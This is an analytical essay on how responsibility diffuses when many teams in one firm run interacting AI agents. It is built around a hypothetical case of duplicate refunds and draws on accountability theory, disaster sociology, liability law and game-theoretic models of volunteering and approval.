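# Diffusion of responsibility when many teams deploy interacting AI agents inside one firm

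## How agents from many teams come to depend on one another

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each party to do less about a problem because others could also act. It is best known in psychology from experiments on bystanders at emergencies. A similar concern now applies to large firms where many teams build their own AI agents, which are software systems that use an AI model to pursue a task by taking actions through tools. These agents call one another, use the same data and run on the same infrastructure, so together they can cause harm even when each team has tested its own part and found no fault. It may then be unclear who should have noticed and intervened, or who must explain what happened.

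Many firms already run agents, though mostly for limited tasks. The best recent figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published on October 26. According to DIGIT's news report *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 financial firms that answered the detailed questions about agents had deployed some. While 46% had agents that carry out actions within preset rules, only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% had agents making payments, executing trades or approving customer outcomes, or planned to within the year.

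Finance is probably not typical. The UK's Office for National Statistics found that about 35% of UK businesses with ten or more staff used any kind of AI in June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40% of respondents from organizations with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organizations stayed at 22%. That survey comes from McKinsey, which sells advice on AI, so it deserves somewhat less trust than the regulators' numbers. None of these percentages measures how many agents each firm runs.

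### From one team's agent to another's

An agent can send emails, run commands and change records, while a chatbot only returns text to a person. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. By default, a scheduler started each agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, and the software suppressed the agent's reply if nothing needed attention. The scheduling was buggy, and people initiated most of the agents' actions during the two-week study. Still, an agent designed this way can run for days without anyone prompting it or expecting to hear from it.

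Every agent in that study had an owner, the person who configured it and could revoke its permissions. Ownership is looser in a firm, where the owner is the person or team expected to maintain and answer for an agent, tool or resource. The firm may still expect this of someone who has changed jobs. An orphaned agent is one that still runs even though its recorded owner has left, has moved or never existed.

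A hypothetical retailer has 12 teams with 10 agents each. Customer support owns a refund agent, and finance owns a ledger agent that records and releases payments. The data team owns a customer-lookup tool, the platform team runs the tool registry and issues credentials, and security keeps the logs.

The dependence starts when finance adds its ledger agent to the agent catalog, the firm's list of agents that staff may find, reuse or call. The entry describes what the agent does and how to send it a request. A developer in support who needs a way to pay refunds finds the entry and writes the ledger agent into the refund agent's instructions. In some systems, the refund agent itself searches the catalog in the middle of a case and uses whichever entry best matches the job, so no person chose the dependency and finance may not know it exists.

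The refund agent also has to identify the customer, so it calls the lookup tool. It finds this tool in the tool registry, the firm's list of the functions, data sources and services that agents may call. The model inside the refund agent receives the tool's description as text and produces a structured request. Ordinary software runs the request and returns the result to the model as text. If the result contains two customer records where one was expected, a conventional program will often crash, which gets somebody's attention, but a language model may accept whatever it receives and carry on.

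The lookup tool answers only callers with a valid credential, such as a digital token. Credentials can be narrow. In the set-up Shapira and colleagues used, for example, a person could give an agent a token that only allowed it to read a calendar. But teams also reuse credentials. Support's ten agents might all use one account that the platform team once set up for the support team, and the lookup tool's records would then show one caller instead of ten.

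Finally, in the handoff, the refund agent sends the ledger agent a message with the customer, the order and the amount. The ledger agent has no other information about the case, and it pays under finance's credentials. The route from the customer's complaint through the refund agent, the lookup tool and the ledger agent to the payment is a call chain. It runs on the firm's shared infrastructure, meaning the credentials, gateways, memory stores and logs that several teams' agents use.

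Each of the retailer's 120 agents has an owner. But the agents make 7,140 possible pairs, and 6,600 of those join agents from two different teams. Most of these cross-team pairs will never exchange a message, but no team owns the ones that do.

### A weekend of duplicate refunds

Some of the retailer's customers have both a web account and a loyalty card, with different customer numbers. Until Friday the lookup tool returned only the web account. On Friday afternoon the data team improves the tool to return every record a person has. The tool passes its tests, since the records it returns are complete and correct. The refund agent makes one refund per record. It passes its tests too, because they run on saved copies of the old lookup results, which have one record per person. The ledger agent's check against paying twice blocks a second refund with the same customer number and order number,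 and it works as designed.

That evening a customer with a loyalty card sends back a coat. The lookup tool returns two records, so the refund agent requests two refunds. The ledger agent compares the customer numbers, finds that they differ, and pays both refunds to the same bank card. The same thing happens with every return by a loyalty-card customer until finance reconciles its accounts on Monday morning.

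| Team | What it could see that weekend | What it could have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Refund cases closing normally; two payments in one case, if anyone opened it | The refund agent |
| Finance | Two postings that each looked valid; a high weekend total | The ledger agent, and with it every other team's payments |
| Data | Its own change; normal traffic and no errors | The change, by reverting it |
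| Platform | Which credentials called what, and how often | Any of the calls, by revoking a credential |
| Security | The whole call chain, in the logs | Nothing directly; it could have asked platform |

The security team had the only complete record, but it searches logs for intruders, and every call came from an authorized agent. The data team knew what had changed but couldn't see the refunds. A person in support who read a single affected case would probably have spotted the problem, but the refund agent existed so that nobody would have to read the cases. Four teams could have stopped the problem in minutes, but none was responsible for monitoring what happens between lookup and payment.

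It is also hard to tell afterwards which part failed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis of agents that work across organizations, describes outcomes with no single point of failure, because no agent shows the behavior in isolation. Depending on how the logging works, investigators may have to reconstruct the chain of events. This is easier for the retailer than it would be for separate companies, because its logs are in one place and its teams have a common boss. Its teams could still disagree about whether to blame the fuller lookup, the agent that paid per record, or the duplicate check that didn't allow for one person having two numbers.

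### Terms that people run together

Accountability means having to explain an outcome to someone who can impose consequences. Responsibility can mean either a duty to see to something or a share in having brought an outcome about. The engineer who changed the lookup tool helped cause the duplicate refunds but never had a duty to look after refunds. A finance clerk whose job is to recover overpayments has a duty to deal with them despite having no part in causing them. The retailer's chief executive will have to account for the weekend to the board without having been directly involved. In a worse version of the chief executive's case, human operators absorb liability for failures they could not have prevented. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on auditing automated decisions, calls this a "moral crumple zone", a term it takes from the researcher Madeleine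 Clare Elish.

Nothing in the story so far involves diffusion of responsibility, because nobody saw the problem and so nobody did less about it on account of the others. It would be diffusion if, on Saturday, an alert about high refund totals had appeared in a channel that support, finance and platform all read, and the engineer on duty in each team had left it to the other two. That case calls for a different remedy, because the refunds went out despite the kind of alert that would have helped in the original story.

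The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome to which many contributed. It can arise even when everyone behaves well. If all five teams had rushed to help on Saturday, there would have been no diffusion, but the retailer would still struggle to say whose failure the refunds were. Diffusion and many hands share a label in *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework of the conditions under which AI accountability breaks down. It uses "intra-organizational diffusion" to mean the many hands problem inside a firm, where roles, teams or levels of hierarchy share accountability until no single actor is answerable. In the framework, accountability cannot exist at all under this condition. That seems too strong, because a firm can appoint someone to answer for refunds however many teams contributed to them, though the appointment wouldn't make that person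 a cause of the refunds.

A responsibility gap is an outcome for which no individual meets the conditions of responsibility, such as having been able to foresee the outcome and prevent it. An outcome that many people contributed to isn't always a gap. If the engineer on the data team knew that the refund agent pays once per record and shipped the change anyway, that engineer meets the conditions, even if nobody can ever prove it. A gap can also arise when one person runs one agent, if the agent does something that no reasonable person would have foreseen. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), a work of formal theory, likewise treats the gap and diffusion as distinct obstacles to individual accountability. It also distinguishes diffusion from "fragmentation", in which different parties are responsible for different aspects of an outcome. The retailer's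 teams would probably see their weekend as fragmentation, with the data team responsible for the records and finance for the ledger.

An oversight gap is an action or interaction of agents that no person or team has both the job of watching and the power to stop. The path from lookup to payment was one such gap. A gap can exist for years without causing harm, and then there is no outcome for anyone to be responsible for. Closing a gap doesn't rule out diffusion of responsibility, since three teams that each have the job and the power can still wait for one another to act. A written policy won't close a gap. In the Bank of England survey, 94% of the firms that answered in full had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, as DIGIT reported, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems.

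### Diffusion among teams and diffusion among agents

Writers on AI apply "diffusion of responsibility" both to the people who own agents and to the agents themselves. The two kinds of diffusion are easy to confuse because they can occur in the same incident.

*AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility*, a column in the Canadian online law magazine Slaw, draws on conversations with leaders in several sectors about who is responsible for AI risk. They repeatedly told the columnist that they had a committee, that IT said it was fine, or that they trusted their people. The committee members usually already had full workloads. IT had typically checked whether a tool was secure and compatible, which doesn't establish whether staff were using it properly. These are one columnist's anecdotes about people rather than AI agents, and they mostly illustrate the lack of a clear owner. Showing that anyone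 did less *because* others could act would require comparing these people with people who had no one else to rely on.

*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) examines cooperative teams of AI agents that have each had alignment training, which teaches them to behave as people intend. It builds on a finding by Shen and colleagues that good behavior in single agents may not always carry over to groups. The paper distinguishes its notion of diffusion of responsibility from the one in formal work by Naumov and Tao, but both conclude that giving a single agent authority over the outcome can prevent diffusion.

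Diffusion of responsibility among agents can be read as a claim that an agent checks or objects less often in a group than it would alone, which doesn't require the agent to feel a duty. This reading is consistent with the usage of Shapira and colleagues, who apply "responsibility" only to human and institutional accountability. When they write that an agent "believed" something, they mean only its observable behavior and its own reports.

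Responsibility can diffuse among agents without diffusing among people, and vice versa. Suppose support ran the whole refund process with four agents of its own, and each passed the double payment along for another to check. Responsibility would diffuse among the agents, but everyone would know which team to call. If six teams instead shared one agent, and each left the agent's faults for the others to report, responsibility would diffuse only among people. Fixing the problem at one level does little for the other. For instance, giving the ledger agent the final say over payments doesn't affect who reads the alerts on a Saturday.

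Failures at both levels make each other worse, according to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*. In a human organization the chain of command determines who bears ultimate responsibility, and the paper finds no equivalent among agents. An orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to other agents, has nominal authority but little view of how those sub-agents reach their results. The sub-agents control the work but lack the wider context. An investigator therefore has to trace responsibility through human designers and operators, then through orchestrators and sub-agents. The paper perhaps overstates how clearly the chain of command settles responsibility among humans. At the retailer, the chief executive does not read refund logs but is the lowest-ranking person with authority over support, finance and data, which report to different executives.

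## Why responsibility is hard to place in organizations

If the retailer's board wants one person to answer for the duplicate refunds, the chief executive is the easy choice, since nobody more junior has authority over all the teams involved. The political theorist Dennis Thompson objected to assigning responsibility this way in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, but little of his argument is specific to them, and he later applied it to oil companies and credit rating agencies.

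### Thompson's argument

Thompson starts from the problem of many hands among government officials. He rejects the two usual ways around it, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone.

The hierarchical model places responsibility on the people at the top. It assumes that decisions run down a chain of command, which they often don't, and that superiors control their subordinates more fully than they do. It can also end an inquiry early. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) describes a familiar ritual in which a leader "takes responsibility", suffers few consequences, and the search for others who were responsible stops. If the retailer's chief executive apologizes to the board, people may consider the matter closed while still no one owns the path from lookup to payment.

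Under the collective model, every member is equally to blame, or the organization as a whole is, so there are no degrees of individual responsibility. If a support engineer had warned that the refund agent shouldn't pay once per record, the engineer would be as much to blame as whoever ignored the warning. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, adds that punishing an organization still affects its members, some of whom have to carry out the reforms. He accepts fines for organizations but objects to holding *only* organizations responsible.

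His alternative is personal responsibility, which requires that the person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome and that the person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

The usual test for a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. At the retailer, there would have been no double payments if any one of three things had been absent: the fuller lookup, the rule of one refund per record, or the duplicate check that relied on customer numbers. Each is therefore a cause, and there are more if omissions count. This test is easy to meet, and meeting it doesn't make anyone the main cause or responsible for the whole loss.

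The test fails when two people each do enough on their own to bring about the outcome. If two data engineers had both queued the same change to the lookup tool, each could truthfully say that it would have gone out anyway. Thompson points out that if this excuse works for one of them, it works for the other, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary without the other sufficient act. He is more lenient toward someone whose replacement would have done worse. According to the student notes on Wikisum, his example is Kurt Gerstein, a Nazi officer who stayed in his post to keep it from someone more harmful. "It's not my job" can also be a fair excuse if the job is remote from the outcome, and the retailer's security team could probably use it.

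Most of the retailer's staff would plead ignorance. Thompson accepts this excuse only if the ignorance was neither deliberate nor negligent. He doesn't require that anyone could have foreseen the particular accident, only that they should have known mistakes of that kind were probable. The data team couldn't have predicted what happened with the coat, but an engineer who changes how many records a shared tool returns should expect that some caller relied on the old number. The platform team could have told the data team who called its tool, so "We didn't know about the refund agent" is a weak excuse.

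Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked the choices they had. Thompson thinks this affects what we can blame them for but doesn't clear them.

He also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. It may be impossible to find the person responsible for "the duplicate refunds" but quite easy to find who released a changed tool without telling its users.

Thompson concedes that the harm from a large failure often exceeds the sum of the individual mistakes. He then turns from who caused the outcome to who should oversee the organization's design. He would not rely on past designers, because there were many of them too and some have left. Instead, he would appoint specific people to monitor the structure and make or recommend changes, so that everyone will know whom to blame if they neglect this. He admits the irony that this means "creating more hands".

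These overseers have to be independent and well informed, but it is hard to be both because the best information tends to come from friends inside the organization. Someone might also have to oversee the overseers, and so on without end. To avoid that, Thompson generally prefers several overseers at the same level with different jobs. He illustrates the proposal with official inquiries into three disasters, but nobody in those cases tried it in full.

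### Who answers, and to whom

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, sorts the options slightly differently in *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998). He separates corporate accountability, where the organization answers as if it were a person, from collective accountability, where each member answers for the whole. His other two models are hierarchical and individual accountability. For the retailer's weekend, corporate accountability might mean that the firm absorbs the loss, collective accountability that all five teams lose their bonuses, hierarchical accountability that the chief executive loses a bonus, and individual accountability that each engineer answers for their own part. Bovens prefers the individual model, provided that the organization leaves its staff enough room to act responsibly, so an engineer who can't delay a release would have little to answer for.

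Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) adds a requirement to Thompson's two conditions, which is that an actor must face a forum, meaning someone who can question the actor, pass judgment and impose consequences. So accountability can be missing even when everybody knows who made the mistake. On Monday the finance team knows about the overpayments and can complain, but it can't require an answer from the data team, which reports to an executive with no refund budget and perhaps no interest in refunds.

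In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she coauthored, revisits them. Nissenbaum considers a person to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault, and accountable if they step forward to answer for it. Each barrier makes it harder to see who should answer for a harm, or makes it easier for that person to avoid answering.

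Nissenbaum's first barrier is the problem of many hands, which she finds at several levels. No one person in a company makes all the development decisions, different groups write different modules, and the finished system depends on other systems and on hardware. Her second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as a fact of nature. Cooper and colleagues think that machine learning makes this excuse more plausible. If a tumor-detection system is 94% accurate, as its makers promised, they can dismiss every wrong diagnosis as part of the expected 6%. Similarly, if the retailer's support team had promised that the refund agent would get 99% of cases right, it might dismiss the duplicate refunds as part of the other 1%, even though they all had the same cause and one fix would have prevented them.

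The third barrier is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet played a part but intended nothing. "The agent paid twice" is true, but the board can't learn from it who chose the rule of one refund per record. The last barrier, ownership without liability, concerns software companies that claim strong property rights while disclaiming responsibility for harm. It fits a single firm least well, since teams don't usually sell each other licenses. A mild version still occurs when support owns the refund agent but the money leaves through finance's ledger, so support doesn't feel the loss.

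These barriers came from real accidents. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, applies them to incidents with radiation equipment, after which the US Food and Drug Administration changed its reporting requirements. The best-known case is the Therac-25, a machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its maker had left out hardware safeguards that earlier models had and relied on software instead.

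### Challenger, Three Mile Island and two helicopters

Philosophers mostly ask whom to blame after the event, while sociologists who study disasters have asked why competent people failed to see them coming. Three of the sociologists' explanations are relevant to the retailer.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is about the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed in the cold. Engineers had known since 1981 that hot gas sometimes damaged the seals. Each time, they studied the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and each safe flight made the next decision easier. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Contrary to the popular story, she found that the managers had mostly followed the rules.

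Vaughan's mechanism probably explains how firms come to tolerate odd behavior from agents over months better than it explains a single bad weekend. Finance could come to accept high weekend refund totals as normal if refunds had run high on four earlier weekends, each time because of a sale. An analyst who then ignored a fifth high total would be making a reasonable inference from experience. In the original story, however, the double payments were new that Friday, so there was no earlier deviance to get used to. The shuttle engineers also met repeatedly to discuss a known fault, whereas nobody at the retailer discussed anything.

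Her other mechanism, structural secrecy, fits the events of that weekend better. The division of labor at NASA and its contractors kept each unit from seeing the whole, even when nobody was hiding anything. On the night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued against flying in the cold, and the officials with final authority never heard about it. Similarly, the retailer's data team knew about the change to the lookup tool, support knew about the rule of one refund per record, and neither had a reason to tell the other. At NASA, however, warnings got lost as people summarized them for their superiors, whereas the retailer's logs held the entire call chain. The security team could have read it on Friday night if it had known what to look for.

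Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), a response to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, attributes accidents to the system rather than to what its staff know. It argues that some systems are bound to have accidents eventually because they combine two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that small faults can combine in ways that nobody planned for or can quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, which means that each step quickly follows the last, with little slack in which to intervene.

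The handoff from the refund agent to the ledger agent is tightly coupled, since payment follows the request with no person in between. The interaction is also complex, because a loyalty card, a better lookup and a sound duplicate check together produced a fault that none of them had alone. However, the retailer could hold every refund for a day, while a nuclear reactor has to be cooled whether or not its operators understand what is happening. Someone chose tight coupling to please customers, so the accident wasn't inevitable in Perrow's sense.

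Perrow also thought such systems were hard to oversee. Tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time for discussion, but complexity requires local discretion, because only the people on the spot can work out what is going on. An organization can't easily provide both. Other researchers think he was too pessimistic and point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seem to manage it. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling.

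Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines an accident in April 1994, when two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. The plan called for aircraft to change radio frequency and identification code when they entered the zone. Helicopter crews routinely did neither, which had never mattered before. Snook calls this slow separation of local practice from written procedure "practical drift". Each unit adapts the rules to its own work while assuming the others still follow them. This causes no harm until the units suddenly depend on one another.

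The retailer would drift in how it handles credentials. Suppose the written rule gives every agent its own credential, but support's ten agents share one account because that was quicker to set up. Nothing goes wrong for a year. Then, on the Saturday of the refunds, the platform team wants to cut off the refund agent and finds that revoking its credential would also cut off the other nine. But the retailer could not have drifted on the path between lookup and payment, because it never had a procedure for that path. Drift in software is also easier to catch, because a script can compare the credential rule with the actual accounts in minutes, while the helicopter crews' habits weren't written down anywhere.

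Snook's case also involves actual diffusion of responsibility. A radar plane with a crew of 19 was there to control aircraft in the area, but its controllers didn't warn the fighters about the helicopters. Snook argues that they stayed silent partly because several of them could each regard the helicopters as someone else's job. A court-martial later tried one officer from the radar plane and acquitted him.

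These cases show that the mechanisms exist and that careful people who follow the rules can still produce a disaster. They don't show how common the mechanisms are, because Vaughan, Perrow and Snook all chose their cases after something had gone badly wrong. Plenty of organizations have secretive structures and drifting procedures but no disaster, and these studies leave them out. A single disaster can also support more than one explanation. In *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, Dan Davies, who wrote a book on how organizations avoid accountability, argues that an account blaming a NASA disaster on the agency's budget pressures can be true at the same time as several others. Vaughan, Perrow and Snook would therefore recommend different repairs to the retailer, and their case studies don't show which would prevent more accidents.

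Conceptual argument has a different weakness. Thompson can show without a case study that "someone else would have done it" is a bad excuse, because it would clear everybody. But reasoning alone can't establish how often engineers rely on that excuse, or whether appointing an overseer makes them more careful.

### The 2026 review

*No One to Blame* tries to be more systematic. It starts with a March 2026 Scopus search for papers that mention AI or algorithms together with words beginning "unaccountab". The search returned 472 results, of which 14 remained after a review of titles and abstracts. Following citations in both directions raised the total to 31, and reading those papers in full reduced it to 15. The paper then codes 27 interviews with AI professionals, of whom 13 were technical, seven legal and seven in between. The result is nine categories of conditions that undermine accountability,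 divided into 20 themes.

Three of the themes concern diffusion of responsibility. The first is the many hands problem inside a firm. The second arises across firms, where accountability gets lost between suppliers, deployers and users. One engineer in the interviews imagined Boeing blaming a supplier for a failure, and thought AI developers might do the same with components made by others. The third, recursive diffusion, covers models that train on other models' output and agents that start other agents, so the set of contributors keeps growing while someone tries to trace it.

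| Theme | Passages in the 15 papers | Passages in the 27 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Within a firm | 25 | 23 |
| Across firms | 24 | 24 |
| Recursive | 11 | 4 |

The paper warns that these counts show how well grounded each theme is, not how common it is. Recursive diffusion has the thinnest support, especially from practitioners. A search for "unaccountab" will mostly find authors who already believe that accountability is failing. The interviews came from a broader project with different questions, and one person coded all of them, though the team discussed the codes. The researchers tried the framework on only one system, an open-source agent called OpenClaw, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. They concede that it may be an extreme case. OpenClaw has hundreds of contributors and no designated owner, so it is a poor guide to a company with managers and paid employees.

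The paper's discussion section softens its claim that these conditions make accountability impossible. It places the conditions on a scale from easy to hard to fix. Diffusion within a firm is at the easy end, where clear allocation of responsibility and some tracking may be enough. Conditions such as an AI system's inability to experience punishment are at the hard end, and no reorganization will change them.

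Recursive diffusion inside one firm seems easier to handle than the paper's description suggests. If the refund agent starts a temporary agent to read a customer's letter, the firm can decide that whoever owns the refund agent also owns the temporary one, and software can attach that owner's name automatically. If the temporary agent misreads the letter, the named owner has to find out why.

### "The firm is liable anyway"

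A lawyer might reply that the difficulty of placing responsibility within a firm doesn't matter much. If the retailer's agents harm a customer, the customer can sue the retailer without knowing which team was at fault. A firm that expects to pay will handle responsibility internally in whatever way is cheapest.

Cooper and colleagues favor strict liability, under which a party pays for certain harms even if nobody proves it was at fault. They argue that this shifts the burden of bad luck from the victims to those best placed to prevent the harm. It also avoids the problem of many hands, because the victim doesn't have to work out which contributor was at fault.

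In the duplicate-refund case, the retailer bore the whole loss, which gave it as strong an incentive to prevent the error as liability could have. The refunds still went out all weekend. An incentive on the firm may not influence the engineers who make the decisions, because they may never hear about the loss.

This is close to Thompson's reason for holding individuals responsible as well as the organization, which is that incentives work on people who can see that their own acts or omissions are at issue. One of his cases is the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. The government held BP responsible for the cleanup and for compensating victims, and a company drilling in deep water must have known that a blowout would be expensive. Yet the national commission that investigated the spill found that BP and its contractors had made a series of decisions that saved time and money but raised the risk.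 The case shows that a firm can face enormous liability and still not organize itself to avoid it. One spill can't show that liability generally fails, however, and there might have been more spills without it.

Liability also covers only part of what people want from responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says that writers often confuse liability with responsibility, and that focusing on who must compensate whom neglects the duty to answer for what one did. An insurer can pay a claim without anyone learning why the harm happened. So the objection holds for compensation, at least where the victims are outsiders who can sue, but not for prevention, which is what the retailer needs.

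### Scapegoats

Naming an individual could also place too much blame on that person. Madeleine Elish calls this the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her version, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish, like Perrow, uses Three Mile Island as an example. Investigators faulted the operators, but a light on the control panel had made a valve appear closed when it was stuck open.

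An essay on AIhub, a site that publishes writing on AI research, argues that Elish's idea doesn't go far enough, because the people who are blamed for a system's failures also quietly correct its errors every day, and the system gets the credit for being reliable. The finance clerk who reconciles the accounts on Monday could be in this position. If the clerk catches small errors every week, the agents seem more reliable than they are, and when a large error gets through, the clerk is blamed for missing it.

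A firm that responds to the duplicate refunds by naming an owner could easily create a crumple zone. Suppose it names the engineer who runs the refund agent. That engineer can switch the agent off but cannot see changes to the lookup tool, and would take the blame for a fault that came from another team. *No One to Blame* calls this "nominal responsibility", where someone is formally responsible but lacks the authority to intervene. It found only three passages on it in the literature and three in the interviews, which seems surprisingly few given how often firms respond to trouble by naming an owner.

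Under Thompson's conditions, people aren't responsible for a fault they couldn't have known about or couldn't have acted on, whatever their position, though an angry board may blame them anyway. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 was so worried about blame that it avoided naming individuals. One of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson thinks avoiding names did harm because the report used phrases such as "information was not shared", which didn't identify whose job needed to change. He allows that investigators needn't publish names or punish anyone, as long as they establish who decided what and what else that person could realistically have done.

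The scapegoat objection therefore holds against careless appointments, but not against naming people in general. To make a fair appointment, the retailer would have to choose someone who can see both the lookup and the payments and can stop them. No such job exists below the chief executive, so the firm would have to create it before it could fairly blame anyone for doing it badly.

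## Formal models of shared responsibility and overloaded approval

If the retailer creates that job, it might give it to several people, expecting that at least one will act when something goes wrong. Whether anyone does depends on what each person expects the others to do and on whether any of them has time to understand the problem. Four formal models cover parts of this question. None is based on data from firms with many agents, so they are mainly useful for showing which assumptions lead to trouble.

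### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyzes a game that fits the hypothetical Saturday alert, which support, finance and platform could all read. Each of n players decides, without talking to the others, whether to act at a cost c. If at least one acts, everyone receives a benefit b larger than c. If nobody acts, everyone gets nothing.

Suppose dealing with the alert takes a team 1 unit of effort and stopping the refunds is worth 5 units to each team. A team on its own would act, since it would gain a net 4 units by acting and nothing by waiting. With two teams, each would rather leave the alert to the other, but would still act if it knew the other wouldn't. The game has stable solutions in which one particular team acts and the rest rely on it. But identical teams that can't talk have no way to settle which team should act, so game theorists usually look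 for the solution in which every team acts with the same probability.

To find it, let q be the probability that a team stays passive. A team that acts gets b − c for certain. A team that stays passive gets b unless all n − 1 others are passive too, so it can expect b(1 − q^(n−1)). If either amount were larger, every team would make the same choice, and that wouldn't be stable. Setting the two equal gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all n teams stay passive is q^n, which is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). With c/b = 0.2, the results are:

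| Teams that see the alert | Chance that a given team acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

As the number of teams grows, the chance that nobody acts rises toward c/b, or 20%. Each extra team might act, but its presence makes the others less likely to, and this slightly outweighs the added chance that it acts. The teams gain nothing by holding back, because each can expect 4 units however many teams there are, the same as if it acted every time.

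Diekmann found a definite solution for rational players only in the version of the game where they can communicate freely. An on-call rota is an easy substitute for that communication. If the platform team is on call for the weekend, it knows that nobody else will act, and the other teams know that they don't need to.

In experiments, people volunteer less in larger groups, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that larger groups will more often have no volunteer, but researchers typically don't find this, according to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the game. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that larger groups were less likely to lack a volunteer.

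The weakest premise is probably that the players are identical. *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) reports an experiment in which one subject steadily lost money until another paid a fixed cost to stop the loss. Most subjects who were the only possible helper acted at once. With two possible helpers, most waited several seconds, and with four they waited longer. Yet the person losing money got help sooner, and more often, in the larger groups. About 30% of the subjects never helped. At that rate, a lone potential helper would fail to help 30% of the time, but a group of four would consist entirely of people who never help less than 1% of the time.

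The experiment also separates two explanations covered by the phrase "diffusion of responsibility". People may feel less bad about doing nothing when others are present, or they may be willing to help but hope that someone else goes first. Campos-Mercade argues that the first can explain why people don't help but not why they help late. A firm might see the difference in its alert logs, since engineers who are waiting for one another will answer late, while those who feel excused won't answer.

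Some people want to be the one who acts. In *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017), subjects could give up $1 or $4 to help a group member who had missed out on a $10 bonus. Depending on the conditions, between 15% and 36% volunteered at the first possible moment, which makes sense only for people who prefer to do the good deed themselves. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the experimenters announced who had paid. Publicly thanking whoever answers an alert may therefore help the retailer more than adding a fourth team to the channel.

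The experiment closest to office life is by Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*. They hired more than 2,000 people on an online labor market to rate forum comments, partly for hate speech. After a first batch, each worker could volunteer for a second, and if at least one team member volunteered, everyone on the team received €0.90. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. The money did matter to workers, since in comparison groups where a worker's bonus didn't depend on anyone else, 68% took the second batch for €0.90 and 27% took it for nothing.

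Workers who expected others to volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, the reverse of free riding. Team size did matter in a further experiment, where the researchers told workers that the extra ratings had no importance beyond the pay. At a volunteering rate of 51%, a team of three would have no volunteers about 12% of the time. A team of 300 would almost always have one, but about 150 people would do a job that needed one. So when staff think the work is worthwhile, a firm may lose more to duplicated effort than to neglect. This may not hold for alerts, however, because Hillenbrand and colleagues asked each worker directly, and an engineer can ignore a Saturday alert without having to refuse a request.

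The model also assumes that every player would gain more by acting than it would give up. Support might not, since it doesn't bear the loss. If support values stopping the refunds less than a free Saturday, it won't act even when it is the only team that can. Removing other teams from the channel wouldn't fix this incentive problem.

### Who gets the final say

The retailer could avoid waiting games by requiring approval before a change goes out. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) examines whether any approval procedure can ensure that two parties never share responsibility for the result.

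In this model, a procedure is a tree. At each branching point, one party chooses what happens next, knowing all the earlier choices, and each path ends in a result such as "release" or "no release". A party is responsible for the result if, at some point on the path to it, that party could have guaranteed a different result whatever the others did. A procedure allows diffusion of responsibility if at least one path ends with two or more responsible parties. The term here describes who had power over the result, not whether anyone made less effort.

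Suppose Friday's change to the lookup tool had needed approval from the head of the data team and then the head of support.

| What happens | Result | Who could have guaranteed a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Data rejects | No release | Nobody |
| Data approves, support rejects | No release | Support |
| Both approve | Release | Data and support |

Two approvers in series thus produce diffusion whenever a change goes out, since either could have stopped it. They also produce a responsibility gap whenever the first approver says no. Data could not have guaranteed a release, because support might have rejected it. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* gives an example with the same structure. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if a board and the governor both support it. If the board refuses, neither could have guaranteed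 that the prisoner would live.

Naumov and Tao prove that any procedure of this kind that never produces diffusion is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that every path passes through a point where one party can guarantee any of the possible results. With only two parties, one of them must have this power from the start.

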